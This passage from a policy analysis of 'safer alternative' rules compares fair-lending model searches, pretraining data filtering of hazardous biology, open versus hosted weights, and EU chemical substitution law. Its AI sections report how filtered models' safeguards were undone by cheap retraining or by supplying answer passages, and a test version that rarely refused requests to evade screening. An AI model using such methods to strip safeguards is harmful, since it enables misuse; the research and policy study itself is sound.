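Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, half from each of two groups, and 80% of the first group and 70% of the second would repay. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would have a 10-point gap between the groups' approval rates. If each model is scored by the share of good borrowers it approves minus the share of bad ones, rejecting 500 good borrowers from the first group would close the gap with the smallest loss in score. The model would then approve 7,000 of the 7,500 people who would repay and none of the others, for a score of 93%. Any model that scores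 lower has, in principle, an alternative with no gap that does at least as well. A more typical model might approve 85% of good borrowers and 35% of bad ones, for a score of 50%.

In general, the threshold is

U* = 1 − min(n₁ / n₊, λ × n₂ / n₋) × (B₁ − B₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay, and B₁ and B₂ are the groups' repayment rates, with B₁ the higher. λ is the weight on approving people who would not repay, which is 1 in the example. Laufer and colleagues call the limit weak because real models rarely come near it. But the rival may exist only in theory, since choosing exactly the right people could require knowing in advance who will repay.

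A company might also say that the search is too difficult. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any better alternative exists is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case as the problem grows. This limit is also weak, because a company with full information about the population could quickly find a model very close to the best one. If the law ignores improvements smaller than δ, the company only needs to get within δ of the best. But real companies have only samples of the population, so they cannot count on getting that close.

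Laufer and colleagues then tried a simple search on real data. They retrained a model up to 100 times, picked the version with the smallest gap on one set of records, and checked it on another. On US census income data, the search cut the gap by 4.5 points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and up to 1 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. The random forests also became slightly more useful by the researchers' measure, while logistic regression became less useful. On a smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, they found no reliable improvement.

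Even when the search worked, it often missed the best model. With random forests on the census data, the search rejected the model that had the smallest gap on new records about two-thirds of the time. This is a problem for Scherer and colleagues' rule, which makes an employer liable only for alternatives it considered and rejected, because an employer searching in good faith would often reject models that later turned out to be fairer.

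### When a developer can stop looking

The vendor FairPlay found alternatives in 300 searches but not in 100, which shows why a developer needs some way to justify stopping. Hays and colleagues propose a rule based on how much the next model is likely to help. The developer trains models one at a time, discards any that are not accurate enough, and keeps the one with the smallest gap. It stops when the expected improvement from another model is no longer worth the cost of training it.

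The developer cannot know the expected improvement, but it can calculate an upper limit:

expected improvement ≤ u × [1 − ((t − 1) / z + 1)^(−1 / (t − 1))]

Here t is the number of models trained so far, which must be at least two, and u is the smallest gap among them. The next model can't improve on u by more than u, because a gap can't fall below zero. The part in brackets is an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat the current best, and z is the chance of error the developer accepts. With z at 5%, the developer can be 95% confident that the limit holds, no matter when it decides to stop.

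Suppose a bank has trained 100 models and the smallest gap is 4 points. Before anyone looks at the results, the 101st model has a 1 in 101 chance of being the best. But the bank may have had bad luck so far, and it chooses when to stop, so the formula uses an upper limit of 7% for that chance. The expected improvement is then at most about 0.3 points. If no model beats the 4-point gap, the bank has to train 768 models to bring that maximum below 0.05 points.

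That could cost more than it is worth. If each model cost $500 to train and check, and closing the gap by one point was worth $10,000, then 0.05 points would be the right threshold. But the bank would spend $384,000 looking for a further reduction worth at most $40,000. The formula requires such a long search because it covers the case in which the next improvement eliminates the gap entirely. If the bank can assume that models with very small gaps are no more common than models with slightly larger ones, the largest possible average improvement is half as big, and the bank can stop after about 350 models.

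The guarantee also requires the developer to fix its training procedure in advance and not use what it learns from one model to design the next, though engineers routinely use such lessons. Hays and colleagues also assume that luck inflates each new record-holder's score at least as much as it inflated the previous one's, which is usually reasonable when a developer picks models by their scores on limited data.

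In tests on the income, employment and mortgage data, each new model after about the first 60 reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average, and in several cases fewer than 10 models captured nearly all the benefit. A developer following the rule would usually have trained tens of models more than necessary, and the rule did worse on the mortgage data. Each model cost about $0.00004 to train, but Hays and colleagues used samples of only 3,000 records. Lenders may have millions, which makes training more expensive and probably leaves less variation to exploit.

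The rule also covers only one way of training. A bank could prove that retraining had stopped helping and still have missed a fairer model that used different information about applicants. Regulators could still use the point at which a company stopped retraining to estimate how much it valued a smaller gap.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The test starts from the hypothesis that there is none and rejects it only on strong evidence, so it will tend to favor the developer when data are scarce. A legislature that wanted uncertainty to count against developers could not adopt this test unchanged.

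### What carries over to frontier models

Repeatedly retraining the largest models would cost too much. Nobody knows how much the results would vary, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on the subject, lists language models among the open questions.

Risk is also harder to measure. A lender can calculate a gap in approvals from a few thousand decisions, but the worst harms from a frontier model may be extremely rare. Suppose one model gives dangerous help once in 100,000 conversations and another once in 200,000. By common statistical standards, a tester would need nearly 5 million conversations with each to tell them apart reliably. The tester would also have to know what dangerous help looks like in every field, and the comparison would still leave out risks nobody thought to test.

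Searching for a less risky design is more practical once a model exists. Hays and colleagues suggest that a developer could use their stopping rule to choose among randomly generated prompts for a language model. A company could likewise try many versions of the standing instructions it gives a chatbot, and stop when further versions are unlikely to reduce dangerous answers by much. For changes to training, developers have to rely on experiments with smaller models, and the results may not hold at full size.

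### Removing hazardous biology from training data

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose language model and publish its weights, and someone proposes first removing text about dangerous biology from the training data so that the model never learns it. Researchers have built both the riskier design and this safer one, and published the results.

An alternatives test would start with what the company needs the model to do. If the company wants a model that can answer expert questions about viruses, the filtered version fails because it was designed not to answer them. Suppose instead that the company wants a general assistant that knows biology at school and college level.

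The next step is to list the candidates. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, describes five current practices in *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*: filtering training data, further training to make a model refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, controlling access, and testing before release. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up monitoring and access control, which leaves filtering and refusal training as the main ways to make the model itself safer. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another candidate, in which the developer trains the model so that its biology knowledge collects in certain parameters, then removes those parameters.

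In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide most of the evidence for the comparison. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They filtered the training data using a list of 6,178 scientific terms, such as "filoviruses". The strictest version of the filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. In a gentler version, a small AI model checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless.

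The researchers then tested each model on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. They used a multiple-choice format and a harder format in which the model could not compare the answers. Random guessing scores about 25% in either format.

| | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Gentler filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
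| Hazardous biology, harder format | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The gentler filter does about as well as no filter on ordinary tasks. With a tolerance of one point on the MMLU test, it qualifies as an alternative, but the strict filter does not. With no tolerance, the gentler filter would also fail, by a tenth of a point, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

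Filtering adds little to the cost of training if the company decides on it early. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that even their most demanding version added only 0.83% to the computation for training. For a $100 million training run, that would be $830,000. If someone proposes the filter after the model is trained, the company has to pay for a second run. With κ at $1 million, the filter therefore passes only if someone proposes it before training, and a review just before release would come too late.

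The filter's effect on risk is harder to measure. Test scores are a poor guide to whether someone could build a weapon, and the original WMDP-Bio test was clearly flawed, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tried to undo the filter's effect by training the finished models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times longer than models with other safeguards.

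But the filtered models still did well on questions about hazardous biology when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A user with a search tool could supply such passages. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented the models from using the passages this way, but no combination of safeguards worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the passages.

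Later studies confirm that filtering can be selective. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of models at Anthropic. This cut the models' advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, with no loss of useful abilities.

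In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Filtering worked better as models grew, so experiments on small models may understate its effect at full size.

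The least encouraging results are in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave. Filtering made the models worse at predictions about viruses and barely affected most other predictions, and the effect again grew with model size. But training the models on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, and this cost less than $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The researchers estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing.

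An attacker would also need the right data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and they think truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. This difficulty protects language models somewhat, but it protects protein models less because most of the relevant sequences are public.

The burden of proof matters less here than in most disputes about AI, because a challenger could point to a public method. But outsiders would struggle to check a company's claim that it had already filtered its data. OpenAI said it had removed hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of an open-weight model it released in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the big companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." O'Brien and colleagues found that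 no frontier developer had explained precisely what it filtered or how well the filter worked.

Under a procedural duty, the company could publish a table like the one above and release the unfiltered model anyway. Under a substantive duty, whether it could do so would depend on δ and on which attackers the regulator had in mind. The filter greatly reduces what someone can learn by downloading the model and asking questions, but it does little to hinder a skilled team with good data. At less than 1% of the training cost, the filter would probably be worth requiring even if it hindered only people who download the model and ask it questions.

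Passing that comparison would not make the filtered model safe to publish. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. O'Brien has written that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and that companies may rely on it too heavily. Anthropic, describing a related method called GRAM, warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

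### Narrow tools and general agents

The filtered and unfiltered models are fairly easy to compare because they do the same kind of work. An AI agent, which plans and acts on its own, is harder to compare with a tool that only answers questions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose such a tool in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain data and would answer questions, but it would have no goals of its own. They argue that it could speed up research and help control more dangerous agents, without the risk that it would deceive people or resist being shut down.

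Whether a Scientist AI could replace an agent depends on the job. A chemist who wants to know which of 50 compounds to test first needs only an answer, so a Scientist AI might serve her as well as an agent would. But a company that wants software written and tested overnight needs a system that can act. The company could ask the Scientist AI for each step and have a programmer carry it out, but the programmer's wages would have to count towards the cost of the alternative. If the company replaced the programmer with a script that carried out each step, the script and the Scientist AI would together be an agent.

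A test limited to existing designs would also leave out a proposal like this one until someone had built a competitive version. If the test included unbuilt designs, a regulator would be comparing the measured performance of an agent with a prediction about the unbuilt one. Regulators could get better evidence by testing a single model on each task with and without the ability to act. That would show where customers needed an agent, but not whether a system designed from the start to have no goals would be safer.

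### Published and hosted weights

A company that hosts its model on its own servers can check conversations, ban users and fix mistakes. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), one early version, in which OpenAI had turned off the separate filters that check conversations, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. If OpenAI had published the weights, users could have removed the filters, and OpenAI could not have corrected copies already downloaded.

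OpenAI took a different approach to assessing its 2025 open-weight model. It trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might (*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*). Even then, the model was less capable than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models. This is useful evidence about how much danger the release would add when o3 was already available. An alternatives test would require a comparison between publishing this model and hosting it.

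Hosting would probably be safer in most cases, but it may not meet the need. A hospital may want to keep patients' records on its own computers. Researchers may need direct access to the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues published theirs partly for that reason. A hosted service could give some researchers deeper access, but they would need the company's permission.

The comparison also has to cover several years, because a test on release day would miss later changes in risk. People will find better ways to modify a published model, and the data they need may become easier to obtain. A hosted model can become safer as its owner fixes problems, or less safe if the owner cuts safety staff or someone steals the weights.

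### When the safer design creates another danger

Chemists call a replacement that turns out to be as bad as the original, or worse, a regrettable substitution. Bisphenol A, a chemical used in thermal receipts, can imitate the hormone oestrogen. After an EU limit on its use in receipts took effect in 2020, many paper makers switched to bisphenol S, which has a very similar structure. In 2023 the EU added bisphenol S to its list of substances of very high concern because it too disrupts hormones and can harm reproduction.

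Bisphenol S was an easy replacement because it resembled the chemical it replaced, but that resemblance also made it likely to be hazardous. A very strict equivalence standard can encourage such mistakes, because the closest substitutes are often chemically related to the original. Regulators can also mistake a lack of evidence for safety, since a little-studied chemical has few known dangers.

Filtering training data may be one case in AI where a design meant to reduce risk can add to it. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from training data. After safety training, the models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. The earlier researchers suspected that a model needs some familiarity with bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to general tendencies such as rudeness, but not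 to precise facts such as how to alter a virus. Rathi and Radford found some support for that distinction, because their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

Suppose a developer removes text about poisons from a chatbot's training data. The chatbot then helps a would-be poisoner in 4 of every million conversations instead of 10, but it gives bad advice to someone who has swallowed something toxic in 5 instead of 2. If the two kinds of failure are equally serious, the change is an improvement, because the total falls from 12 to 9. If bad medical advice does more than twice as much harm as helping a poisoner, the change makes the chatbot more dangerous.

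With several risks, a regulator could require the weighted total to fall by at least δ:

w₁ × [R₁(d) − R₁(a)] + w₂ × [R₂(d) − R₂(a)] + … ≥ δ

Each w is the weight on one kind of harm. The regulator could avoid choosing weights by accepting an alternative only if it was no worse on any listed risk, but then a slightly higher score on one risk would rule out a design that was much safer on all the others. A reasonable compromise is to use weights for ordinary harms and refuse any substitution that clearly increases the chance of a catastrophe.

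Neither method helps with a risk that nobody has measured. A developer should run the same broad set of tests on both designs, including tests of abilities the change was not meant to affect, and report untested risks as unknown instead of leaving them out. A regulator could also approve a substitution for a limited time, as REACH does with its permits, and review it after people have used the new design. This works for a hosted model because the developer can restore the old version if the new one proves worse. A developer can't recall published weights, so a substitution in an open-weight model needs more testing before release.

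## Whether substitution rules changed which chemicals are used

Some laws that require companies or officials to consider substitutes for hazardous chemicals are old enough for researchers to study the results. Use of the substances on the EU's authorisation list has fallen sharply, but how much of the fall the law caused is less clear, because companies also give up chemicals when customers object, factories close or technology changes.

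### Sweden's production records

The best evidence comes from Sweden, where companies must report each year how much of certain hazardous chemicals they produce. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) used these reports in *Causal impacts of the REACH Authorisation process on the use of substances* (2021) to follow 97 substances from 1992 to 2016. By the end, 36 had moved to the authorisation list, where use needs a permit. The other 61, which were only on the candidate list, serve as the comparison group. They are a better comparison than ordinary chemicals, whose use might have followed a different trend anyway.

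The analysts weighted the 61 substances so that their combined history matched that of the listed ones before listing. They then used the weighted group to predict what would have happened to the listed substances if nobody had listed them:

effect = average of [ln(actual volume) − ln(predicted volume)]

The result was −0.528, so listing appears to have cut volumes by about 41% (1 − e^(−0.528) ≈ 0.41). ECHA reports this as a fall of about 40% within five years. The estimate is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval from a 3% cut to a 64% cut. But it passed some sensible checks. Actual and predicted volumes moved together before listing, and the analysts found no effect when they pretended that listing had happened three years earlier.

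ECHA warns that the result may not apply to other countries, and that Swedish consumers may still have bought foreign goods made with the same chemicals. The choice of comparison group may also distort the result. Companies were already under pressure to give up substances on the candidate list, so the study may understate the effect of the law as a whole. But if a company replaced a listed substance with one from the comparison group, the gap between the groups would grow with little gain in safety.

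ECHA's second case study was less conclusive. It used a European pollution register to test whether putting a substance on the candidate list reduced releases into wastewater. Releases of 1,2-dichloroethane, a carcinogen, fell by about 66% between 2011 and 2017, while the change predicted from the comparison group was close to zero. Releases of nonylphenols fell by an estimated 74%, but the drop began two years after listing and the result failed a robustness check. For octylphenols, the analysts could not find a combination of other pollutants with a similar history to use as a comparison.

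Even the 66% figure is hard to credit to the threat of authorisation. According to ECHA's *Changes of market volumes of chemicals subject to authorisation in 2010-21* (2022), more than 99% of 1,2-dichloroethane use does not require authorisation, because factories turn the chemical into PVC plastic and the law exempts that kind of use.

### Falling volumes across the EU

In the 2022 study, which covered the whole EU, ECHA estimated that use requiring authorisation fell by 45%, from 1.3 million tonnes in 2010 to 0.7 million in 2021. Measured from each substance's sunset date, the drop was about 20%. Total chemical use in the EU fell by only 2% between 2010 and 2021, so a general decline explains little of the drop in the listed substances.

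These are rough estimates because companies have to state a volume when they register a substance but don't have to update it every year. ECHA filled the gaps by interpolating between reports or assuming that the last figure still held. Coal tar pitch made up almost 90% of the 2021 total. Use of five phthalates, which make plastic flexible, fell by about 90%, and use of most other listed substances fell by about 80%.

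ECHA did not claim that authorisation had caused the decline. It thought that some companies had probably overstated their volumes in 2010, while others had used the chemicals more efficiently, closed or moved abroad, or found substitutes. Tetraethyl lead, a fuel additive for small aircraft, shows how a simple trend can mislead. Its use fell by an estimated 92% even though its sunset date was not until 2025, and ECHA attributed the fall to newer engines that do not need it.

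An earlier review, ECHA's *Socio-economic impacts of REACH authorisations* (2021), contains more dramatic figures. It covers 2010 to 2020 and concludes that uses requiring authorisation had ended for 24 of the 54 listed substances. Nobody had applied by the deadline for 15 of those 24, and ECHA predicted that nobody would apply for the other nine. But a missing application proves little if nobody was using the substance. By 2022, 25 listed substances had no applications, and companies had registered only five of them in 2010.

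The review also reports a 97% fall in volume, a figure that covers only the first 24 authorised uses to reach their review dates.

| | Uses | Tonnes a year in first application | Tonnes a year at review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company did not seek renewal | 16 | 6,978 | 0 |
| Company sought renewal | 8 | 12,190 | 587 |
| Total | 24 | 19,168 | 587 |

These 24 uses are probably not typical. The first authorisations to expire were mostly short ones, and a company is more likely to get a short authorisation if it already has a substitute and needs time to install it. The first column of tonnages shows the amounts companies asked permission to use, which may be more than they used.

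ChemSec, a Swedish group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, disputed the 97% figure in an article that Bioplastics News reprinted as *The EU Chemicals Safety Fairy Tale* (2021). It pointed out that companies had registered more than five million tonnes of substances on the authorisation list, and that registered volumes had fallen for only five of 40 substances since 2010. ECHA's later study answers most of this objection, because registrations of 1,2-dichloroethane alone came to about five million tonnes, nearly all for exempt uses. But ChemSec was right that the 97% came from companies' applications and did not describe total production.

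The results are less encouraging for hazardous chemicals in general. The European Environment Agency's *Growth of the EU chemicals market* reports that use of substances known or presumed to cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction grew by 8% between 2010 and 2022, while use of other substances grew by 37%. Most of these hazardous substances are not on the authorisation list, so the list could be working well and still have little effect on their total use.

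### What companies used instead

A fall in a chemical's use is good for health only if the replacement is safer. *The implementation of the substitution principle in European chemical legislation* (Slunge, Miguel and colleagues, 2023) reports that EU use of trichloroethylene, a cancer-causing solvent for cleaning metal, fell by about 95%, from 53,000 tonnes in 2010 to 2,650 in 2022. Water-based cleaning was available for many jobs, but most companies switched to perchloroethylene, a closely related solvent with similar hazards. The EU classifies perchloroethylene only as a suspected carcinogen, so it isn't on the candidate list. ECHA also concluded that two of the main substitutes for the listed phthalates needed EU-wide restrictions of their own.

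The glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, did better. They had long used arsenic trioxide, and when it went on the authorisation list in 2012, they decided to look for a substitute rather than apply to keep using it. The Italian government set up a research programme, and its researchers found a workable mixture of other compounds. Some glassmakers adopted it or changed their technique, while others stopped making the kinds of glass that needed arsenic. ECHA reports that average arsenic levels in the island's air fell by 98%.

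The same review describes a company that was developing a cancer treatment and used less than 10 kilograms of 1,2-dichloroethane a year. Its foreign owner moved production out of the EU to avoid the uncertainty of applying for authorisation. The move would appear in EU statistics as a reduction in the chemical's use, although that use continued elsewhere.

### The effect of listing and the effect of the analysis

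A company that uses a listed chemical faces questions from customers, a sunset date and the cost of applying for an authorisation. The Swedish study measured the combined effect of moving a substance to the authorisation list, so it cannot show how much the alternatives analysis contributed.

A company survey offers some evidence that substitution usually starts before the application stage, when the analysis is due. For *Impacts of REACH restriction and authorisation on substitution in the EU* (2020), ECHA contacted 554 companies and industry associations, and 96 companies answered. Of these, 36 said the authorisation process had prompted them to replace a chemical. They gave 48 answers about when they had started. Eight named the application stage, 12 the candidate list and 13 the authorisation list, and the rest named earlier screening or the formal recommendation to list the substance.

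The survey also asked companies why they had made the change. Of the 265 reasons they selected, 19% were REACH restrictions, which ban or limit a use directly, and 15% were authorisation. Customer demand and the company's own sustainability policy each accounted for 13%, and financial benefits for only 2%. The sample was small and came mainly from companies that the rules had affected, so it probably overstates the importance of regulation across industry.

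The timing makes economic sense because an application costs about €200,000 per use on average, and a company with a cheap substitute can avoid that by switching. Companies that apply tend to have no easy replacement. The requirement to write an analysis can still influence a company that never submits one, since it has to consider the alternatives before deciding whether to apply.

For companies that applied, the analysis seems to have affected how long they could keep using a substance more than whether they could. By December 2020, ECHA's committees had recommended authorisation for every application they had assessed. But they recommended shorter periods than the applicants wanted for 114 uses (42%), in some cases because the analysis had not convincingly ruled out an alternative appearing soon. On average, applicants asked for 11.5 years and the committees recommended 8.8.

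### Authorisations granted despite alternatives

The environmental law charity ClientEarth argues in *How to find and analyse alternatives in the authorisation process* that the Commission has authorised dangerous substances even though alternatives were available, and it blames the way officials evaluated those alternatives. The applicant writes the analysis of alternatives and may lose its authorisation if it identifies a suitable substitute, so it has little reason to look hard for one. Slunge and colleagues add that applicants often consider only substances that would work in their existing equipment. Public consultations have produced little useful information about other options, and a method that uses no chemical may have no manufacturer to argue for it.

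The lead-based pigments case supports ClientEarth's complaint. According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, member states and outside parties had given the Commission reliable information about substitutes before the General Court annulled the pigments' authorisation. The Commission refused authorisation for the last uses in 2022, and use of the pigments in the EU ended that year, seven years after the sunset date.

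In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice annulled an authorisation for chromium trioxide, a carcinogen that companies use to plate metal. The European Parliament had brought the case. The Court annulled the authorisation mainly because the applicant had not provided enough information about the risk to workers and others, so the ruling deals less with alternatives than the pigments ruling does.

Refusals appear to be rare, although neither ECHA's reviews nor the Ombudsman's reports give a total. The Commission's list of decisions includes refused or withdrawn applications for lead chromates and some uses of chromium trioxide, according to the regulatory news service CDX. The list also shows that the Commission extended many chromium authorisations to July 2030. In April 2026 the European Commission (2026) granted a French electroplating company only part of the authorisation it sought for chromium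 trioxide. The pigments case is better evidence that the test is weak than a low refusal rate, which would not by itself show weakness because companies with good substitutes seldom apply.

Delays may matter more than refusals. A company that applies on time can keep using the substance until the Commission decides. The law gives the Commission three months to draft a decision after receiving the committees' opinions, but the European Ombudsman found that it took 14.5 months on average. Some cases took up to 54 months. A company can therefore gain years of use from a weak application. The Ombudsman's June 2025 *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* confirmed a finding of maladministration and faulted the Commission for having no clear plan to reduce the delays.

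The Commission blamed the large number of applications. It had adopted 10 to 20 decisions a year when the system began and prepared more than 90 in 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will be more transparent in its decisions on authorisation*. It also feared lawsuits if it refused applications that the committees had supported. It told the Ombudsman that the system had proved too burdensome, especially for widely used substances, and that the Commission had become more cautious about adding substances to the list.

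The European Commission's *Workshop for substitution of targeted hazardous chemicals supporting background document* (2024) describes the process as "very resource intensive" for companies and authorities, and substitution as slow. Chromium plating shows why, because a coating that protects less well against corrosion may be acceptable on an aeroplane seat but not on safety-critical parts outside the cabin. If officials treat both as one use, they will either allow chromium where it is unnecessary or ban it where it is needed, but if they assess every part separately, they may never finish.

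### Comparing pesticides one product at a time

EU pesticide law requires national authorities to check whether a safer product or method could replace any pesticide containing an active ingredient that the EU has classed as a "candidate for substitution". A 2018 Commission study, which Slunge and colleagues cite, covered 278 of these assessments, and in none of them did officials find an alternative that would have triggered a replacement. For biocides, such as disinfectants and rat poisons, officials found no viable alternative in 92% of 1,394 assessments between 2013 and 2019.

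The rules make a replacement hard to find. A substitute product must already be approved for the same crop, pest and method of application. For environmental risks, guidance calls for roughly a tenfold difference in safety, which sets δ very high. Officials also want several pesticides that work in different ways to remain available, so that pests do not become resistant. They consider a non-chemical method only if at least three synthetic pesticides with different modes of action are available for the same use. The French authority stopped 21 assessments between 2015 and 2018 because of concerns about resistance.

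A less restricted search for alternatives can give very different results. Researchers who examined alternatives to neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees, found at least one non-chemical option in 78% of the situations they studied. This suggests that the official rules exclude many options before anyone compares them in detail, though it does not prove that farmers could have switched at reasonable cost.

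Between 2015 and 2022, the share of pesticide products containing candidates for substitution fell by about six percentage points in both France and Germany, but rose by five in Sweden. Slunge and colleagues attribute the falls mostly to manufacturers letting approvals lapse instead of seeking renewal. As with REACH, companies seem to have responded more to the prospect of having to reapply than to an official comparison of their product with a substitute.

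### Massachusetts and California

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires companies that use large amounts of listed chemicals to study how they could use less and write a plan, but they don't have to carry it out. The state also provides technical advice and funds an institute that researches safer methods. According to the European Commission, between 2000 and 2020 companies in the state cut their use of toxic chemicals by 75% and their releases by 91%. Their use of trichloroethylene fell by 95% between 1990 and 2020.

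Those are large reductions for a law that never requires a company to switch, but the figures have no comparison group. Manufacturing employment in Massachusetts fell by roughly 40% between 2000 and 2020, so some of the reduction probably came from factories that closed or moved. Federal air pollution rules also gave companies reasons to use less solvent. The law covers only large users, so a company that cuts its use to just below the threshold can drop out of the statistics while still using the chemical. The totals also don't separate the effect of the plans from that of the state's free advice, which may have mattered more to small companies without their own chemist.

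California's Safer Consumer Products programme, which began in 2013, gives regulators more power. The state lists a combination of chemical and product, such as methylene chloride in paint stripper. Manufacturers must then remove the chemical, stop selling the product in California or submit an alternatives analysis. After reading the analysis, officials can require anything from a warning to a ban.

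The programme has been slow. Its first listing, of flame retardants in children's foam sleeping mats, took effect in 2017, and the programme had completed fewer than ten listings by the end of 2023. It does not collect annual reports as Massachusetts does, so its effect on total chemical use is unknown.

Some companies decided to drop the chemicals before California listed the products that contained them. Large retailers decided in 2018 to stop selling paint strippers with methylene chloride, and the state's listing took effect in January 2019. Major carpet makers stopped using PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals, before the state listed carpets containing them in 2021. California had announced its interest in both products years ahead, which may have helped. But people had also died from paint stripper fumes, campaigners were pressing retailers, and the federal government banned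 consumer sales of strippers with methylene chloride in 2019.

Tyres are a harder case. The additive 6PPD stops rubber from cracking but breaks down into a compound that kills coho salmon. California listed it in 2023, and the manufacturers' first analysis, in 2024, identified chemicals for further study but no ready replacement. The analysis will not bring a quick switch, because no company wants to sell tyres that may crack. But it could still be useful, since it makes competitors pool their research and shows the state which options they have tested.

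### When such a rule changes practice

Companies seem most likely to switch when a regulator names a specific hazardous chemical, sets a date after which using it requires permission, and makes permission expensive or uncertain. Companies with cheap substitutes can then switch before officials have to judge any alternatives. The evidence is weaker for rules that only require companies to study alternatives. Massachusetts may have succeeded with this approach, but nobody has separated the effect of the plans it required from the effects of other changes in the state's industry.

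For AI, this favours a short list of risky practices over comparing designs for every new model. A regulator could, for example, announce that from a certain date developers would need permission to publish the weights of a model trained on detailed virology papers. Most developers would probably filter their data instead of applying. But if they could satisfy the rule by removing only the papers on an official list, some would keep equally dangerous material from elsewhere, much as metal-cleaning firms switched to perchloroethylene. The rule would work better if it covered the model's dangerous abilities as well as its training data.

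A legislature would also have to decide what happens while an application is pending. REACH lets existing uses continue, partly because stopping them could close factories. A developer with the same right could publish its weights on the day it applied, and they could not be recalled if the regulator later refused. If the developer had to wait, a delay like the Commission's 14.5 months could make the model obsolete before its weights could be released. The regulator would therefore need a short deadline and enough staff to meet it. In the meantime, the developer could offer the model on its own servers if its safeguards there were good enough.

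## Whether reviewing alternatives changed public projects, pathogen research and lending

Companies record chemicals in tonnes, so researchers could measure how use of a substance changed after it was listed. The effect of reviewing alternatives is harder to measure for highways, virus experiments and credit models, because nobody records the design that an agency, scientist or lender would have chosen without the rule. Researchers have instead compared first proposals with final decisions, read the files of courts and review panels, and questioned the people involved.

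### Dams, highways and timber sales

Early studies of environmental review were discouraging. In 1978 Hill and Ortolano examined water projects planned by the Army Corps of Engineers and the Soil Conservation Service, and found that NEPA's requirement to consider alternatives had "only a cosmetic effect" on the projects, according to the summary in Adelman and Glicksman (2017), *Presidential Politics and Judicial Review*. In *Improved Formulation And Presentation Of Water Resources Project Alternatives*, Congress's audit office, GAO, urged the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation to give Congress a better basis for deciding whether a project was needed and which alternative would best meet that need.

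Randolph and Ortolano (1976), in *NEPA and the Consideration of Alternatives*, followed a single case. The Corps's San Francisco District began studying water supply and flooding on California's Carmel River in December 1970, eleven months after NEPA took effect, so the law could have influenced planning from the start. The researchers traced the work until February 1976 and spoke to Corps planners, other agencies, the local water company and the Sierra Club. By then the district was proposing a large dam that would raise the area's water supply from about 22,200 acre-feet a year to 58,200, while regional planners expected people there to use 23,500 in 2000. The dam had other purposes besides water supply, but after five years of environmental analysis the district still favored a very large reservoir. Because the study covers only one project, it is weak evidence about the Corps as a whole.

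*Coping with Complexity* (Paluch 1985) examined 26 decisions by the Michigan Department of Transportation about where to build highways. It used a statistical model to estimate which features of a route made the department more likely to choose it, and included a detailed history of Interstate 69 between Charlotte and Lansing. Environmental factors had little influence on the final choice, while cost and compatibility with regional growth plans mattered much more.

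The department had dealt with some environmental problems earlier, when its engineers first drew the routes and avoided certain sensitive areas, so all the final routes avoided them too. But these were mostly places and features that a specific law protected. NEPA's general call for harmony between people and nature had little influence. The public also gave its views mainly in the later stages, when the remaining routes differed little and the questions were mostly about engineering.

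Paluch's results suggest that a study of alternatives can come too late to matter, and that planners respond more to a named hazard than to a general duty to consider harm. The chemical laws suggest the same. A researcher who looked only at the final route would have missed the changes that did occur.

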